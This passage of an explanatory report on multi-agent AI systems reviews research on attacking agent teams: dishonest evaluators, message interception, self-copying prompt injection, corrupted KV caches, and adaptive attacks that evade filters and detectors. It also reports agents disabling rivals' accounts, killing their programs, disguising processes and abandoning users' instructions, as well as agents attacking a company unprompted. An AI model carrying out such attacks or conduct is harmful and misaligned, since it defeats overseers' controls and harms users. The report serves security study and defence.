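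In a second experiment, Jo and Park had eight honest evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, score ten answers to one question. They then added dishonest evaluators that gave 100 to a dishonest worker's answer and 0 to all the others. The system chose an honest worker's answer when there were up to six dishonest evaluators, but chose the dishonest worker's answer when there were seven, even though the honest evaluators still outnumbered them.

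An ordinary average would have done almost as well as the geometric median. In the published scores, the eight honest evaluators gave the best answer a total of 710 points and the dishonest worker's answer 181. Each dishonest evaluator adds 100 points to the dishonest answer's total, so the average fails with six of them and the geometric median with seven. The dishonest answer was also easy to spot, because Jo and Park's dishonest workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. Honest evaluators would give a plausible lie a higher score, so it would need fewer dishonest evaluators to win.

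### Messages altered on the way

An attacker may be able to control the messages a worker receives without controlling any of the workers. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker's model intercepted the messages to one agent and sent that agent new instructions, revising them after judging how well the last ones had worked. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in the AutoGen toolkit, with GPT-4o as both attacker and victim.

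| Attacker's aim | Chain | Tree | All agents talk to one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answers to biology questions | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% |
| Add a function that scans the user's files to a program | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% |
| Make the team refuse to answer biology questions | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% |

Discussion helped against changed answers, but those should have been easy to catch because the attacker's answer was a letter not among the options. Discussion hardly helped against the added function, which left the rest of the program working. The attacker succeeded in changing biology answers 43.9% of the time when it targeted the second of three agents to speak, and 95.3% of the time when it targeted the last.

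He and colleagues also attacked two systems that write software. In MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, it succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through the two agents involved in coding, but never through the two that take part only in planning, apparently because ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase. The study tested no defences.

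### Planted text that copies itself

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied attacks in which instructions planted in an email, PDF or web page also make each agent copy them into its output. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, ordinary planted instructions rarely got past the second agent, but self-copying ones could reach the whole team.

GPT-3.5 Turbo withstood these attacks more often than GPT-4o did, but not because it was more careful. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, it had usually ignored the planted text, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo more often failed to act on the text or garbled it when copying. A more capable model may be better at both recognising an attack and carrying it out.

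Lee and Tiwari's defence labels each agent's message so that the next agent can tell it apart from the user's words. Labelling alone did not stop the spread, but it worked well when combined with other safeguards.

### Four defences together

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested 14 routes for planted instructions in a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. They ran each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate of the three. They added each of four defences separately, then combined them.

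| Defence | Through the user's input | Through tool results | Through agents' messages | Through the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the agents' instructions | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| A filter on every message | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited to each agent's role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| A monitor for unusual traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
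| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall success rate of 31.2% before the defences and 4.2% after them, although the last row averages only 3.2% over the 14 routes.

Signing agents' messages has a surprisingly large effect, though the drop to 2.8% may depend on how the test inserted its messages. A signature exposes a forged message, but an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction still has its key and signs whatever it writes. A company should therefore not expect the same protection when the sender is a misled worker.

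The filter wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of honest jobs with 15 messages would have at least one message flagged. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations of defences give no false-alarm rate.

### Attackers who know the defence

Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of 50 attacks per route and caution that an attacker who adapts could do better. A study of single models by Nasr and colleagues, described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supports this warning. They adapted their attacks to twelve defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates for many of these defences were near zero.

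Brito and Baquero measured the same effect in a team where each worker sends the coordinator a short written statement and its *KV cache*, the numbers a model stores as it reads. On 65 questions with Qwen3-4B, the team gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time when workers shared their caches and 23.1% of the time with text alone, a difference that could be due to chance. A checker that reads only the statements cannot detect a corrupted cache, so they built a filter that rejects a worker whose stored numbers are unusually large.

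| One worker's cache | Right answers without the filter | Corrupted caches the filter rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 32.3% | – |
| Partly replaced with random numbers | 0% | 65 of 65 |
| Partly multiplied by eight | 0% | 65 of 65 |
| Tuned to do harm while keeping a normal size | 7.7% | 0 of 65 |

The filter made no mistakes until the attacker designed attacks to evade it, after which it caught none of them. A trained detector also failed against an attack tuned to evade it. Removing the worker it rated most suspicious left 9.2% of answers correct, while removing workers at random left 10.8% correct. The tuned attacks required full access to the coordinator's model. Versions made without that access did much less harm, so a company that keeps its model weights private faces a smaller risk.

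Brito and Baquero had more success with an integrity code, which works much like a signature. In a replay of recorded runs, it accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The code protects a cache only after an honest worker has sent it, because a compromised worker can attach a valid code to a false cache.

*AgentSys* (2026) also tested its defence against attackers who knew how it worked. The system isolates the text that each worker reads and lets only fixed fields return to the main agent. With GPT-4o-mini, results against a handwritten attack and an automatically refined one varied between scenarios.

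*Compositional Threat Analysis* argues for controls that do not depend on recognising an attack. For example, a hijacked agent cannot send a secret over a connection that the system does not provide. Paul and Nandy's limits on tools are a control of this kind, and no agent in their tests used a tool outside its role. But the limits alone reduced attacks through tool results only from 43% to 34%, because an agent can still do harm with the tools it is allowed to use.

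## Records and reports from agent teams at work

Recorded runs of agent teams show which faults arise naturally, whereas in experiments the researchers choose which faults to introduce. AI companies' own reports describe far larger teams than most experiments have used.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in more than 1,600 traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did during a run. The traces come from seven systems, including the software-writing teams MetaGPT and ChatDev. Human experts drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure from about 150 traces, and a model checker that agreed with the experts 94% of the time labelled the full collection. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, gives the share of each kind:

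| Group | Kinds of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%) | 44% |
| Between agents | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) | 32% |
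| Checking the work | Wrong verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 24% |

The middle group's share overstates how much handoffs contribute to failures, because it includes cases where an agent acts against its own reasoning, which can happen when no other agent is involved. Without those cases, the group accounts for 19% of failures. Withheld information and ignored input together make up less than 3%.

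That is surprisingly little compared with the experiments on lost requirements, in which some models dropped the crucial fact or rule more than half the time. One reason for the difference may be that someone reading a trace easily notices an agent repeating the same step ten times, but can miss a rule that no agent mentioned after the first handoff. Agents may also receive the right information and fail to use it. Meiklejohn describes *Silo-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,620 experiments in which agents exchanged the facts they needed but often could not combine them into a correct answer.

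Weak verification is easier to address. Systems with an agent assigned to verify the work had fewer failures, and adding a check against the task's overall goal improved results by 15.6%.

The seven systems failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. They used GPT-4-generation models on different benchmarks, so the range can't be used to rank the systems or predict how often a team would fail today. The shares measure how often each kind of failure occurs, not how much harm it does. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), another study that Meiklejohn reviews, inserted 15 kinds of fault into three systems. When one agent was told to accept another's instructions unconditionally, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes this to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones.

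### Naming the agent and the step at fault

A company that knows agent teams often fail at verification still needs to find out which of its own agents to repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could work this out from the record of a failed run. The paper's dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

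The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were not accurate enough for practical use either. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

The search is much easier when the company knows what went missing. If the vendor's engineers get access too early, someone can read the handoff records in order and find the first one without the rule about the security review. Xu and colleagues traced limits through their office tasks this way and found that most losses happened at the first handoff. The method works only if the company kept every record, and it does not help with a failure that nobody thought to look for.

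### How Anthropic's research system divides and checks its work

Claude's research feature answers questions by searching the web and the user's documents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a job in five steps:

1. The lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its own context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts several workers at once, usually three to five. Each gets an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and boundaries for its part of the task.
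3. The workers search separately and return condensed findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to start more workers.
5. A separate citation agent reads the finished report and the source documents, and finds the place in a document that supports each claim.

In earlier versions, the lead agent gave the workers shorter instructions. When it wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Other early versions started 50 workers for a simple question. The lead agent's prompt now includes suggested effort levels, from one agent making three to ten tool calls for a single fact to more than ten workers for complex research.

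The boundaries in step 2 divide the labour and are not prohibitions of the kind Sun and colleagues studied. A worker that only searches and reads needs fewer such prohibitions than one that can open accounts.

The citation agent only matches claims to documents, and a claim can match its source even when the source is poor. Testers noticed that early agents chose web pages written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic then added guidance on source quality to the prompts. When Anthropic tests the whole system, a model scores whether the claims match the cited sources, whether the sources are good, and whether the report covers everything the user asked for.

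A team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. By Anthropic's count, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many as a chat. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. A single agent might therefore have closed some of the gap if it had used as many tokens as the team.

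Stanford researchers made that comparison on two sets of multi-step reasoning questions. They tried five team designs with Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given the same amount of computing, a single agent nearly always did as well as a team or better, according to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the text the agents read. The study did not include web research, where workers can read different pages at the same time, so it does not show how much of Anthropic's gain came from the extra tokens.

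### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

In the search for security flaws described earlier, Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum. They chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings before a separate arbiter agent made the final decision. The team found far more flaws than the agents working separately, but the two arrangements differed in more than teamwork:

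| | Team of 45 | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where they searched | Anywhere in 15 projects | Assigned parts of each project's core code |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens per flaw | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |

Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when counting only flaws in the core code. Much of the advantage may therefore come from being free to search where flaws were easier to find, which separate agents could also do. A run with the same budget and search area but no forum would have isolated the effect of cooperation.

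The team did develop habits that separate agents could not, such as building tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. A team running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws. Anthropic does not say how many submissions the peer reviewers or the arbiter rejected, so nobody can tell from these results whether peer review was worth adding to an arbiter.

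### Many agents changing one program

Agents that build one program together depend on one another far more than agents that search for security flaws, where one agent's miss does not spoil the next agent's search. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each team had a forum and a shared code repository. All the games were bad, and it made little difference whether the prompts assigned roles or appointed one agent as chief executive.

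The models differed more in how they handled *pull requests* (proposed changes to the shared code). Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the team merged and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

| Model | Proposed changes merged | Work on one another's files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 | Few | Agents changed the same files, then abandoned changes that conflicted |
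| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most | More than the other models that merged most changes |

In teams of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents 980. The Opus 4.8 agents mostly avoided conflict by keeping to their own files, so a company that looked only at merged changes would wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem. The two workers in the vendor job could avoid conflict in the same way and still return incompatible dates.

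Cursor, which makes programming software, reports better results from agents that record their decisions. It had an old and a new version of its agent team rebuild the database program SQLite from the 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. The old version got stuck in conflicting changes. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the new version passed every test in a hidden suite in all four configurations. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 planned the work and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 carried it out.

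Cursor had found that two planning agents sometimes designed the same feature in different ways without knowing it. In the new version, agents write design decisions in shared documents. Code that relies on a decision refers to the document, and the compiler checks the reference. If two changes still conflict, an agent that wrote neither resolves the conflict.

Cursor also varied what reviewers could see. One got the worker's full transcript, another only the output, and a third only the codebase. None of them caught everything, but together they were more reliable. Kohli instead used several models to judge the same evidence, and the nine judges were only about as useful as two. Cursor's new version changed many things at once, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product.

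### Agents with conflicting assignments

Two handoff records can each be complete and still contradict each other. Anthropic reproduced such a situation after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It asked three copies of the same model to rewrite a server program in three different languages, without telling them about each other. All three worked on the same machine for four hours.

Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and disguised their programs as someone else's. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the conflict never ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some of those runs one agent had first locked the others out.

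A truce did not always give the users what they wanted. In the better cases, the agents removed the harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a performance contest between the languages, and the agents whose languages lost stopped following their users' instructions. One agent planned to propose measures that looked neutral but favoured its own language.

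Suppose the engineering department tells one orchestrator to open a vendor's access on 1 March, and the security department tells another to keep it closed until the review. The company has to name an owner for the vendor's access, and the accounts system has to refuse changes to it from anyone else. Signatures would confirm that both instructions were genuine, and tighter permissions would stop the agents from disabling each other's accounts, but neither would decide whose instruction counts.

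Better cooperation would not be enough either. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that they had formed teams and divided up the work without anyone telling them to.

### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest agent team with a detailed public account worked on *formalizing* the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing the proof in Lean so that a computer can check every step. This task suits a team unusually well. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

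Anthropic first used a team of agents to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days under a researcher's direction. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who was formalizing the theorem by another route, describes the result as a complete proof. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on and shows which are ready to prove.

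In November, a team of 1,000 agents running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 repeated the job without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers, and asked them to prove the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. It also gave them the definitions, a one-sentence outline of the proof, and 47 smaller results from the September proof. The agents had to organise everything else.

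Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own branch of the code. In earlier trials, Anthropic put 100 agents on one machine, and more than half of those runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The agents claimed tasks, exchanged notes and logged finished work in a shared database that could handle 1,000 of them writing to it at once.

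A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), adds the course of the run:

| Stage | What the team did |
|---|---|
| First 10 minutes | The lead created five tables in the database, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. |
| First assignments | It gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 helpers. |
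| After about 27 minutes | The team had proved three statements. The lead set aside 47 that the helpers thought too hard for the time available, and moved nearly everyone to the other ten. |
| About 70 minutes of work | The helpers proved all ten. |
| The long middle | The team returned to the hard statements. Helpers increasingly created subtasks and claimed them without waiting for the lead. |
| Final stretch | The lead put about 750 helpers on the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, a result on which Wiles's proof depends. They divided it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. |
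| 28.4 hours | The helpers proved Langlands–Tunnell. |
| 28.7 hours | Lean confirmed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. |

To complete a task, a helper had to write a proof, check it with Lean, and submit it to the main branch, where a grader checked it again. Reporting success was not enough. Lean also checked how the pieces fitted together. If a helper divided a statement badly, the team might waste hours on a false or useless subtask. But a bad division could not get into the final proof unnoticed, because Lean accepts a proof only when every result it relies on is proved and each step follows.

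The exact statements also made unusually good handoff records, because a helper that picked up a subtask received the complete, unaltered formula to prove. Lean could not check whether the original statements and definitions were the right ones, but Anthropic had supplied those, and few business tasks come with statements this exact.

At one point an agent put the chance of finishing Langlands–Tunnell below 1%. If the lead had dropped the statement for good, the whole job would have failed. One wrong estimate is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution with rules such as AWS's, which pass work to a person when an agent's confidence is low.

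Lean checks only the proof, so Anthropic needed separate controls on the agents' conduct. Martin and colleagues report that the agents had no internet access, that a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and that a monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

The September and November teams kept the state of the project in a shared record that any agent could search, instead of passing it along in summaries. The failed attempts before Prove2Me suggest that this matters, although Anthropic did not test the 1,000 agents without a database. In another Anthropic test, agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, in one case submitting 2.4 million jobs, of which the system accepted 117.

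### What a larger team adds

The November team took 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the earlier run. It used a third of the earlier run's 6 billion output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Team size does not explain all of the improvement, because the November run also used a newer model and could build on results already proved. The report covers one run, so it shows that a team of this size can succeed but not how often.

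OpenAI has not isolated the effect of team size either. In September, 10,000 of its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within a few days. Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. The company had not tested this because such runs are expensive. Brown credited the model for most of the result and would not attribute even 10% to the use of many agents.

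When Anthropic varied team size, the largest gain came from increasing it from one agent to ten. Teams of 100 running on Claude Opus 5.5 were well ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up with more time.

Economists model this kind of diminishing return by assuming that N workers finish a job Nᵡ times as fast as one. The exponent χ (usually written as λ) is 1 when workers never get in one another's way and 0 when extra workers add nothing. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that it is 0.5 to 0.7 for teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for teams of people. With an exponent of 0.6, 1,000 agents would finish a job about 63 times as fast as one agent but do about 16 times as much work in total.

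It is still unclear whether a team of agents can do anything that a single agent could not do with enough time. Understanding AI describes a comparison by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams scored higher on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and computing power. On one task, only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, and the Fermat project was also a task of this kind.

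### Advice to merge agents back into one

Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, published in January 2026, advises many companies to use fewer agents. It describes teams that spent months building separate agents for planning, execution and review, and then found that better instructions for a single agent worked as well. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks.

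Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) explains how to merge existing subagents into the main agent. It recommends giving one agent short descriptions of its tools and *skills*, which are sets of instructions for particular jobs, and letting it load the full text only when needed. In comparisons at several large companies, this design often produced better results than either a team of subagents or one agent with a very long prompt, frequently at lower cost. One customer's system ran about twice as fast with a single agent.

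Many of the surplus agents exist because each department built its own. Anthropic describes companies with hundreds of overlapping subagents that nobody owns, and prompts where every team has added a rule until the rules conflict. Each department also tests only its own part, so nobody measures the final result. The vendor job could easily have been split between access and contract this way, if the IT department built one agent and the legal department built the other.

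The October article keeps subagents for three situations:

- The main agent's work measurably suffers because its context has grown too long.
- Several tasks can run at the same time, each in a fresh context that the system discards afterwards.
- The agent picks the wrong tools, or its instructions conflict.

A lookup is a good example of the first. In the January guide, a customer support agent needs only an order's status and date. A subagent can read 2,000 tokens of order history and return 50 to 100, so the main agent can concentrate on the customer's technical problem. The handoff drops nearly all of the text but little useful information, because the developers know in advance which details the main agent needs.

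Models do not always judge well how many subagents to start. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists starting more than the task needs among the behaviours developers may have to correct.

Merging agents can also break something that worked. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), an article on a German trade site, describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a customer support agent became faster after agents were merged but answered a delivery date question itself instead of checking with the shipping specialist. In the vendor job, the equivalent would be a single agent stating from memory that the vendor has passed its review.

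The evidence for the advice is obviously biased. Anthropic does not name the customers, and an article on removing subagents would be unlikely to include companies whose subagents outperformed a single agent. KIberblick notes that the article also promotes Anthropic's own migration tools, whose benefits nobody has independently confirmed. But Anthropic charges by the token, so advice to use fewer tokens runs against its immediate interest. KIberblick also cites tests by Vals AI, which found in October that agent teams cost much more and rarely did better.

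A company can make the missing comparison on its own work. Anthropic suggests starting with about ten tasks whose correct results are known, then folding in one subagent at a time and checking which tasks change from success to failure. It also recommends running each task more than once, because in one of its examples a new fault appeared in only one of two runs. Ten tasks are enough to expose a large problem, but a fault that occurs in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of never appearing in ten runs. If that fault lets a vendor into the network before its review, the company needs many more trials, or a check in the accounts system that does not depend on the number of agents.
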